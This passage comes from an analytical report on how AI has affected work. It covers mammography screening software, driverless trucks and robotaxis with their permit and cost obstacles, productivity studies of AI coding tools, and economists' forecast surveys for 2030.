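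Caution about autonomous reading is justified because a fault in widely used software could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed, whereas a radiologist's blind spot harms only that radiologist's own patients. Much depends on where a developer sets the threshold for a normal scan. In Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer version did so for 93.5%. If software had signed off every mammogram below the highest score, the old version would have passed about 13% of those cancers as normal and the new one 6.5%. An autonomous product would presumably use a much stricter threshold, but someone has to check that it is strict enough.

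The early mammography software also supports requiring stricter evidence, because it led to needless biopsies even though the FDA had approved it. Requiring a doctor's signature is not a complete safeguard either. In a 2004 trial, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while a separate group without prompts caught 68%. Many of those given prompts seem to have assumed that a mammogram without one showed no cancer.

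Delay also harms patients. About four fifths of the heads of British radiology departments know of patients who got worse because a shortage of radiologists had held up their care. Software that safely cleared normal scans would give radiologists more time for the rest. The case for allowing it is therefore strongest in screening, where most scans are normal and large trials are possible, and much weaker for rare conditions, where there are too few images to test the software properly.

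### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Hinton's forecast of what software could do was wrong for 2021 and is only partly right for 2026. There is much less evidence for it outside breast screening. Another radiologist tells Xataka that AI reads chest and bone X-rays in emergency departments about as well as an ordinary radiologist but not as well as a specialist in the area. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Knowable Magazine that even software that is more reliable than people on average makes some mistakes a person would not, so someone still has to evaluate its decisions.

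Better software alone would not have emptied radiology departments, however. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. If software had taken over all the interpretation in 2016, hospitals would still have needed 64% as many radiologists for the same number of scans. If the number of scans and the remaining work had both grown by 5% a year, hospitals would have needed the original number of radiologists again after about nine years. A radiologist who works from home and reads scans all day would have been far more exposed. But for the occupation as a whole, Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists could have been wrong even if software had become as good at interpreting images as he predicted.

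Approval and payment matter most where software already reads images well. They help explain why American hospitals don't let it report on normal mammograms without a radiologist, but not why assistive software saves so little time. British hospitals don't depend on Medicare's payment rules, and most of them have AI, yet few report less work. The large saving in Sweden came when the trial's organisers used the software's score to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Adding the same software to an unchanged routine would have saved little or nothing.

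Gans takes the radiologists' survival as a reason to be more confident about other jobs, because theirs seemed clearly at risk. But demand for radiologists has grown rapidly, rules require a doctor's signature, and software still can't do most of their reading. An occupation without these protections could fare quite differently.

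## Driverless trucks and taxis: feasibility, permits and cost

Long-haul truck drivers spend most of the working day driving, which developers want to automate, so their job looks more exposed than a radiologist's. It is also one of the four occupations in the AI Impacts surveys, so a forecast by AI researchers can be compared with what has happened in one industry.

### What researchers and companies expected

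In 2016, researchers gave an even chance that by 2027 unaided machines could drive trucks better and more cheaply than people (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

| Round | 50% date for truck drivers | Answers on full automation, from the same block of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2027 | 97 |
| 2022 | Later than in 2016 | 202 |
| 2023 | Earlier than in 2022, but still later than in 2016 | 774 |

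Grace and colleagues published the dates from the 2022 and 2023 surveys only as points on a graph, among milestones expected by roughly the mid-2030s. The wider invitation list in 2023 does not explain why that survey's date was later than the 2016 one, because authors from the two original conferences and authors from the new venues gave dates only 0.2 years apart in 2023.

In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 44 years sooner than those who had studied in North America. But the two groups nearly agreed on when AI could replace truck drivers, at 10.2 and 10.6 years, while those who had studied in Europe said 13.2. Perhaps they agreed because self-driving cars were already on the road and everyone had seen the same demonstrations. Their agreement did not make the forecast a good one, and researchers had moved it later by the next survey.

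AI Impacts (2022) asked about "present-day occupations". Present-day truck drivers not only drive on motorways but also back up to loading docks, couple trailers, check loads and find their way through towns. A system that handles only the motorway part of a trip therefore does not meet the definition.

The survey results are easy to misread. HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) presents a figure from the 2022 round as "90% automation within the next 50 years". The 90% is the probability that the whole occupation will be automatable, not the share of drivers who will lose their jobs. The 2017 paper on the first round opened with the remark that self-driving technology might replace millions of driving jobs over the coming decade, which went further than the survey results.

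Companies promised much more in those years. In August 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later, Lyft's president predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None of this happened. The companies made these promises to customers and investors without giving probabilities, and the researchers, with their date of 2027, were at least more cautious.

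### Trucks, taxis and the people still helping them

Aurora Innovation, which makes self-driving systems for heavy trucks, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. By October, it had five trucks regularly carrying freight and had passed 100,000 driverless miles, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025). Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, puts the total at 440,000 miles by June 2026. A truck with one human driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year and would take a little over four years to match that total.

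In February 2026 Aurora announced that it was tripling its network to ten routes, apparently five connections counted once in each direction. Trucks run from Dallas to Houston and Laredo, from Fort Worth to El Paso and Phoenix, and between El Paso and Phoenix. Volvo and its partners launched a competing service in Texas in the autumn of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

For much of this time, an observer rode in the cab. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* describes a "partner-requested observer". The partner was probably the truck's manufacturer, because Aurora planned to drop the observer by fitting its system to another make of truck. The truck is still technically driverless if the observer never touches the wheel, but the haulage firm saves no wages.

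Driverless taxis are well ahead of driverless trucks. In April 2025 Alphabet, the owner of Waymo, told investors that Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in the United States. Waymo had about 1,500 cars then, so each made around 24 paid trips a day. A taxi company can start in a few well-mapped districts at moderate speeds, and a taxi that cannot handle a situation can usually pull over. A loaded truck at motorway speed needs more than 500 feet to stop. AI Impacts did not ask researchers about taxi drivers, so there is no researcher forecast to compare with the progress of driverless taxis.

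Driverless taxis also rely on human help. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the cars, for instance about a blocked road, although the company says the staff do not steer. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, relied on people more heavily. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Neither service would meet a strict reading of "unaided machines".

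It is hard to show that driverless trucks drive better than humans. American traffic causes a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even a flawless record over 440,000 miles would provide almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Aurora relies on testing instead and says it ran more than four million tests before approving the February software, but it designs those tests and decides what counts as a pass.

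### Who has to give permission

In the United States, each state decides who may operate driverless vehicles, while federal agencies set vehicle standards and the rules for interstate trucking.

Texas legalised driverless vehicles in 2017 and required no special state permit until a 2025 law introduced one. California has required permits throughout. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use, while the Public Utilities Commission decides who may charge passengers. The DMV's rules excluded vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, including every long-haul truck. In April 2025, the department proposed admitting them.

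Texas had allowed driverless trucks for more than seven years before Aurora started its service, and nobody had run a regular driverless freight service on the state's public motorways in that time. California would probably have had none before 2025 either, even if it had lifted its ban in 2017. The ban may have begun to matter since then, because it prevents driverless trucks from continuing from the network's western end in Phoenix to the ports of Los Angeles.

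Aurora's software releases suggest that driving ability limited its driverless operations in Texas. The first release covered Dallas to Houston, the second added night driving and the third added El Paso. Until the fourth, in February 2026, the trucks could not drive themselves in rain, fog or heavy wind, and Aurora says that bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. Some developers may also have held back in Texas, despite its permissive law, for fear of lawsuits or a political reaction.

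The best-known federal obstacle is a rule that the driver of a broken-down truck must place warning devices, such as triangles, on the road within ten minutes. A truck with no one aboard cannot do this. Aurora and Waymo asked for an exemption in 2023, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused it in December 2024. In October 2025, more than two years after the request, Aurora announced that the Department of Transportation had approved an exemption. It lasts five years and lets the trucks use warning lights on the cab instead, according to the German investor report *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026). Aurora had already started driverless service six months before the approval.

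GM faced a larger federal problem with the Origin, a Cruise vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal safety standards assume that a vehicle has both, so GM applied for an exemption in 2022. It was still waiting in July 2024, when it shelved the Origin and blamed regulatory uncertainty as well as cost. The rules stopped this vehicle but not Cruise's service, which had always used converted Chevrolet Bolts.

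Getting legal permission may be a bigger obstacle in Britain. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but the government expects the full approval system to start in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from 2026. A company with a roadworthy vehicle in 2025 could have carried paying passengers in Texas that year, but in Britain it would have had to wait at least until the pilots.

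### Why Cruise did not come back

Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 and its robotaxi business closed about a year later, so at first glance a regulator ended the service.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what they could do safely. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, including in Texas and Arizona, where no regulator had told it to.

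Regulation does not seem to have been Cruise's main obstacle. Waymo, under the same regulators, kept carrying passengers in San Francisco and expanded to Los Angeles. Other states still allowed Cruise to operate, but when it resumed driving in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston in 2024, it did so with people behind the wheel.

The driving fault does not explain the whole delay either. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software that had made the car pull over after a crash. The fix took weeks, but the driverless service never resumed. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, GM stopped funding the service, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

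A driving failure and Cruise's lack of candour led to the suspension, which began the delay, and cost made the closure permanent. It is plausible that losing the permits scared off GM and that the money would otherwise have lasted longer, though comparing two companies can't settle this. But even before the accident, the service had 1.5 workers per car and was far from being cheaper than taxi drivers.

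### What a driverless mile costs

For a driverless vehicle to pay for itself, the savings on drivers have to cover the equipment, the support staff and a share of the developer's fixed costs, as with the bakery in the MIT study. American trucking firms spent about 80 cents a mile on drivers' wages and 20 cents on benefits in 2024, according to the American Transportation Research Institute. A driverless system that only replaces the driver is therefore worth about $1 a mile to them.

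Aurora is still far from that. In the third quarter of 2026 it had $3 million in revenue and lost $234 million, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). At that rate, its costs, net of any other income, are about $950 million a year. The table divides that sum among fleets of different sizes.

| Trucks in service | Aurora's costs per truck per year | Per mile, at 100,000 miles a year | Per mile, at 200,000 miles a year |
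|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $47 million | $474 | $237 |
| 1,000 | $948,000 | $9.48 | $4.74 |
| 30,000 | $31,600 | $0.32 | $0.16 |

The table's fleet of 20 trucks is roughly the company's current size, and 30,000 is its target for 2030. Much of the spending is on development, which a mature company could cut, so the table overstates the long-run cost. But it leaves out costs that rise with each added truck.

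Suppose, with invented figures, that each truck's sensors and computers cost $100,000 and last five years, that one remote worker on $80,000 a year looks after ten trucks, and that insurance costs an extra 10 cents a mile, roughly doubling the usual amount. If each truck drives 200,000 miles a year, these come to 24 cents a mile. The remaining 76 cents would cover Aurora's present costs once it had about 6,200 trucks. At 100,000 miles a year, it would need about 15,300 trucks, because each would earn less and its equipment would cost more per mile. If every truck needed its own remote worker, Aurora would need about 12,000 trucks even at 200,000 miles a year.

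The case for driverless trucks therefore depends heavily on keeping them moving. Federal rules require drivers to rest for ten hours after at most eleven hours of driving. At a steady 60 miles an hour, a driver who starts with all eleven hours available needs about 27 hours to cover the 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, including a half-hour break, while a driverless truck needs about 17. This cuts the trip time by nearly 40%, a little less than the "nearly in half" that Aurora claims, and lets the owner get more work out of an expensive vehicle.

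Bad weather reduces this advantage. Weather constrained the trucks 40% of the time in 2025. Even if they had stood still for all of that time, they could have driven for an average of 14 hours a day, which is more than a person may legally drive. But a high average does little for a customer whose delivery is late. The February software may therefore matter as much to the economics as any fall in the price of sensors.

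For taxis, the number of support staff can determine whether removing the driver saves money. At 24 paid trips a day, a car makes about 8,800 trips a year. If a support worker costs $60,000 a year, Cruise's ratio of 1.5 workers per car would cost about $10 a trip, the same as a driver who earns $20 an hour and completes two trips an hour. One worker for every 20 cars would cost about 34 cents a trip.

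### What haulage firms and drivers say

The haulage firms that have signed up give practical reasons. Value Truck will first use driverless trucks on the routes from Dallas to Laredo and from Fort Worth to Phoenix, according to Aurora, and wants its own drivers to concentrate on local freight. Paxton says drivers are hard to recruit, despite good wages, because the hours are long and the work is hard.

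Customers named in a supplier's press release are not a representative sample of the industry, and their commitments are less firm than they sound. In October 2026 Charger Logistics signed a non-binding letter of intent for up to 500 trucks, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. Aurora's shares fell 13% that day, when it also published its quarterly results.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which speaks for some drivers, is more sceptical. In an October 2025 letter to the Department of Transportation, it accepted that autonomous vehicles might improve safety in some conditions but argued that they create new risks. It also complained that mostly voluntary reporting leaves truckers and the public "in the dark" about how safe the vehicles are. OOIDA's members would lose work to driverless trucks, and it publishes Land Line, which reported the letter. The association's complaint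 about reporting is still reasonable, because much of the evidence on Aurora's trucks comes from Aurora.

### Dividing up the delay

Until 2025, the main obstacle in Texas was that no developer had a truck it was prepared to send out regularly without a driver. AI Impacts had asked about this kind of feasibility, so the 2016 forecast can't be defended by pointing to slow adoption. At the end of 2026, driverless trucks cover a handful of motorway routes in the south, and nobody has shown that they do the whole job better or more cheaply than a driver. An even chance by 2027 could still have been a fair estimate at the time, since such events fail to happen half the time. But the researchers who gave later dates in 2022 and 2023 were probably right to do so.

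Since 2025 the delay has had more to do with manufacturing and money. In October 2025 Aurora said it aimed to have hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026. In early December 2026 it had just over 20 built or in its fleet. finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reports that late hardware and quality checks on components had slowed assembly. Permits had not caused the shortfall. Aurora planned to build 20 trucks a week from the beginning of December, which would give it about 100 by the end of the year.

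Deployment cost has therefore mattered more for trucks so far than anything else the researchers' question left out. Permission has mattered less in Texas, though it could become the main obstacle in California or Britain once companies have vehicles to sell there. The cost problem will take time to solve. Roush, which assembles Aurora's trucks, was aiming for a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). At that rate, Aurora would need more than six years to reach the 6,200 trucks in the example above, although it expects to generate more cash than it spends from 2028. It is counting on a third generation of hardware, due to enter production in 2027, to reach tens of thousands of trucks.

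Even if 30,000 driverless trucks were operating in 2030 and each did the work of two drivers, they would replace only about 60,000 of the country's more than two million heavy-truck drivers. Most haulage firms could still truthfully report that AI had not changed how many drivers they employ.

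## Software development: fast adoption, slower gains in finished products

Programmers can start using AI the same day with a subscription, without a permit or new equipment. They also understand such tools better than most users do and can check much of the output by running it. If a software firm gets little out of AI, the reason is therefore unlikely to be the need for approval or the price of the tools. It is more likely to be the technology itself, the way the firm works or the demand for what it makes.

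### How much developers use AI

In the *Developer Survey 2025* from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 51% of professional developers said they used AI tools every day. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), more than 70% of developers reported daily use by 2026. Use of agents, which carry out a whole programming task instead of suggesting the next few lines, has grown faster. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 37% of respondents used agents at work daily in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025.

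These growth rates are approximate because, as Our World in Data points out, frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey, and its main question about AI changed in 2026. Still, only about a quarter of American businesses report any AI use, so developers are far ahead of the average firm. Yet the share of developers who distrust the accuracy of AI rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, according to Tech Brew (2025).

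The companies that build AI report high shares of AI-written code. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Both figures are self-reported, and both companies sell AI coding tools. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) gives an outside estimate, using software trained to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million code changes on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of American functions in the programming language Python.

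All of these are measures of adoption, and none of them counts the time that engineers spend checking the code.

### METR's trial, and why its result no longer holds

Early experiments found that AI made programmers faster. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same assignment and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. But an assignment written for an experiment may suit AI better than ordinary work does.

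In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested AI on the ordinary work of 16 developers of large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

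Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each, and reported their own hours. Because they had defined each job before the coin flip, using AI to split the work into smaller pieces or pad the code could not make them look more productive.

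| Estimate | Change in time when developers may use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (from +2% to +39%) |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | −18% (from −38% to +9%) |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% (from −15% to +9%) |

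In the first trial, AI made the developers slower. The margin of error is wide, but it excludes the speed-up that everyone expected. Different definitions don't explain the mistake either, because all four groups of estimates concerned the same quantity. The experts had read a detailed description of the experiment, and the developers gave their second estimate after doing the work. In this trial, people who study AI and people who use it both overestimated how much it helped.

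The setting was difficult for AI because the developers had known their programs for years, which left them less to gain from help, and the projects have strict standards for new code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, many of them specific to this kind of work. They warned that the result might not hold for other developers or later models.

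The last two rows of the table come from a second experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Both ranges include zero, and METR calls the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR now paid $50 an hour instead of $150. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, but says the data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

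METR measured the 19% slowdown in a few experts using the tools of early 2025, so it is a mistake to quote it as the effect of AI on programming today. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the speedup the developers believed they got and the slowdown METR measured is more relevant today, because surveys still rely on such beliefs.

In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from using AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-value work very quick. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would once have taken a week, but she might never have thought the chart worth a week's work.

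Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may well have been more willing to do so. Separately, METR (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate that it made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The note treats this as a rough upper limit because people choose to use AI where it helps most.

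### A company that doubled its pull requests

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. In June 2025, the technology chief of an unnamed mid-sized software company told the engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company set no limit on their spending on AI tools. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

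The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The order to double output had little effect on its own. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, kept rising as they used it more, and had doubled after about nine months.

Other things changed at the company during those months, so the researchers compared each developer's progress with that of colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. By their preferred method, AI raised output by about 50%. Two alternative methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, and the second was not statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. It is much more certain that AI raised output than by how much.

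The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this tempts people to cut their work into smaller pieces. Longer pull requests are only weak evidence of more substance, since AI tends to write longer code. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. METR's first trial also involved large, mature projects, which may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

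The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |

Since the total had tripled, the last row implies about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, little more than the growth in the number of reviewers. Reviewers evidently did not get much faster at careful reading. Most of the additional pull requests got either a human approval without comment or no human review.

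There was no early sign of damage from AI-written code. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss faults that take years to surface, or a gradual decline in developers' understanding of the code.

Cost did not hold this company back either. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. But $856 is still small compared with an engineer's monthly pay. By contrast, The Pragmatic Engineer quotes the technology chief of a sports company who struggles to keep the finance chief supportive because the benefits are hard to prove.

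This company is an unusually favourable case, and He and colleagues present their estimates as closer to an upper limit than an average. Evidence from elsewhere shows a weaker version of the same change in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. The difference vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

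Findings also differ on whether AI-written changes wait longer for approval. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from agents merge faster than those from people, possibly because agents get simpler tasks. At the company with the doubling target, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

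### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Writing code takes only part of the time needed to make software. Dubach (2026), in a personal blog, puts it at 25–35% of the work. The share varies among firms, but 30% can serve as an example.

Suppose a new feature takes a team 100 hours. Writing the code takes 30, reviewing and testing it takes 25, and everything else, such as agreeing on what to build, designing it and releasing it, takes 45. If AI makes writing the code five times as fast, that step takes 6 hours and the whole feature takes 76. The team can then finish about 32% more features in the same time.

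In general, if writing is a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast, output grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used to work out how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster. The table gives the team's gain under three assumptions about review and testing.

| Speed of writing code | Review and testing unchanged | Review and testing take 20% longer | Review and testing take half as long |
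|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | +18% | +11% | +38% |
| 5 times as fast | +32% | +23% | +57% |
| 10 times as fast | +37% | +28% | +65% |
| Instant | +43% | +33% | +74% |

Making code writing instant instead of five times as fast adds 11 percentage points if nothing else changes. Halving the time for review and testing adds 26 points, even if writing remains only five times as fast.

The table's figures also hold only if people who save time on writing code can spend it on the other stages. If only a few senior engineers may review code, and their days were already full, the team at first finishes no more features than before, however quickly the code is written. Letting more people review can raise the gain from zero to 32%. But rearranging staff can't raise it above 43% while the other stages take as many hours per feature as before.

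Given these shares, the company with the doubling target could not have reached it just by writing code faster. It also had to spend fewer human hours per change on the later stages, as it did with review. Even after merging, a pull request is not yet a finished product.

### From code to products that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains through to finished products, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version published for others to use.

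| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

This study's best-known figures are increases of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. Each figure is a sum of the effects of successive tools, which the researchers estimated on different groups of developers, from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to people who adopted agents in 2025. The 180% includes about 34 points from agents that work entirely on their own, but the 30% leaves these agents out because they cannot publish releases. Counting only the other two kinds of tool, the increases are about 145% in commits and 30% in releases.

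The percentages are averages of individual developers' changes, so an occasional programmer counts as much as a professional. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 6 and another from 50 to 60, the average increase is 110%, but their combined total rises only 27%. With agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Total coding has therefore probably grown by much less than the headline figure.

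The fall from one stage to the next appears among both active and inactive developers. Developers who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features also became more active, but only for a few weeks, so a burst of enthusiasm does not explain the gains. The estimate for releases is the least certain because it excludes most developers, who had published nothing in the weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code, while the effects of two rival tools could not be distinguished from zero.

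The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and growth resumed in Google's store after years of decline. But Demirer and colleagues found that the total use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores they studied. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025. These are imperfect measures of value because people can rate or download an app without getting much out of it, but they give no sign that users gained much from the additional apps.

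### A passing adjustment or a lasting limit

One explanation is that firms need time to adapt. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that firms must reorganise, make complementary investments and improve skills to gain from any technology (Fortune, 2025). Computers bought between the 1970s and the 1990s produced gains only after firms had reorganised their work around them. This explanation fits both the nine months that developers needed to double their pull requests and the small gains in old code.

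But the models also improved during those nine months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two influences. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real releases. Demirer and colleagues have better evidence. They followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks and found that the gain in commits declined, levelled off, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a much better model. If practice had been the main cause, the gain should have grown steadily between releases, so better tools seem to have mattered more than experience, at least for commits.

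Better tools may have less effect on how much work gets through review. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared merged pull requests before and after model upgrades and found no increase. It counted only pull requests merged within a week, so it could have missed extra work if reviewers were overloaded.

The case for a lasting limit rests on how poorly additional code makes up for missing human effort. Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with people's work. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25, a low value. In the standard form of such a model, if the earlier stage produces *x* times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces more by a factor of

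(0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once for each of the five later stages predicts 9.1% more releases, close to the 10% the researchers measured. Even with unlimited code, the prediction rises only to 9.5%.

Agents have already passed that ceiling, with 20% more releases, probably because they help with later stages as well as with writing code. The ceiling therefore applies to tools that only write code, and only while people do the rest of the work. The company with the doubling target has shown that a firm can hand over much of its code review to AI within a year, but its present measures would not catch the faults that will determine whether it should have done so.

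Software firms have less control over demand. Even if the new apps were as good as the old ones, more apps compete each month for the limited time people have for them. The new apps may also be worse, or users may not have found them yet, and the data do not distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use. A hospital that needs a better booking system doesn't have to find an audience for it, so the time needed for design, review and testing probably limits such software more than demand does.

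## Asking the same people about capability and the economy

AI researchers and executives may differ because they have different expectations of the technology, or of firms and workers. Surveys that ask each group a different question can't show which. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the same people to estimate the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and to forecast growth, employment and other outcomes for the United States. Respondents made these economic forecasts both overall and assuming each scenario had come true.

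The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, where several of the authors work. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The organisers invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, offered them $100 an hour and used the answers of 121, or 2.5%. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, compared with 16 minutes for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, so the answers are probably more considered. But people willing to spend a working day on a questionnaire may not be typical of their professions.

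### Three scenarios for 2030

Each scenario describes what AI can do in research, problem-solving, creative work, independent action and robotics. The table gives some of the examples.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Fast improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of research in months or days |
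| Driving | No car that can drive everywhere | Robotaxis that go wherever a human driver can | Robotaxis 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Unload a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do housework in any home in the world, faster than most people |

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios concern capability, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep firms from using AI's capabilities. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and as reliable as a human professional. This resembles the AI Impacts condition that machines work "more cheaply" than people, but Karger and colleagues specify that the computing must cost no more than a 2025 professional's salary for the same working time.

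That leaves out engineering, maintenance and checking, which made up nearly all the costs in the bakery example. Read literally, the test also excludes the price of a robot's body. AI could therefore meet every condition of the rapid scenario and still not be worth buying for many firms.

Respondents imagined a panel of experts meeting at the end of 2030 and gave the chance that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, rather than the chance of the scenario itself. They also saw experts' average answer to a similar question in an earlier survey, which was about 30% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. Seeing this may have drawn their own answers closer together.

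### Large advances in AI, ordinary growth

The chances in the table are averages, and the other figures are medians. The labour-force participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It excludes the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons. The rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
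|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Yearly growth 2025–29, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
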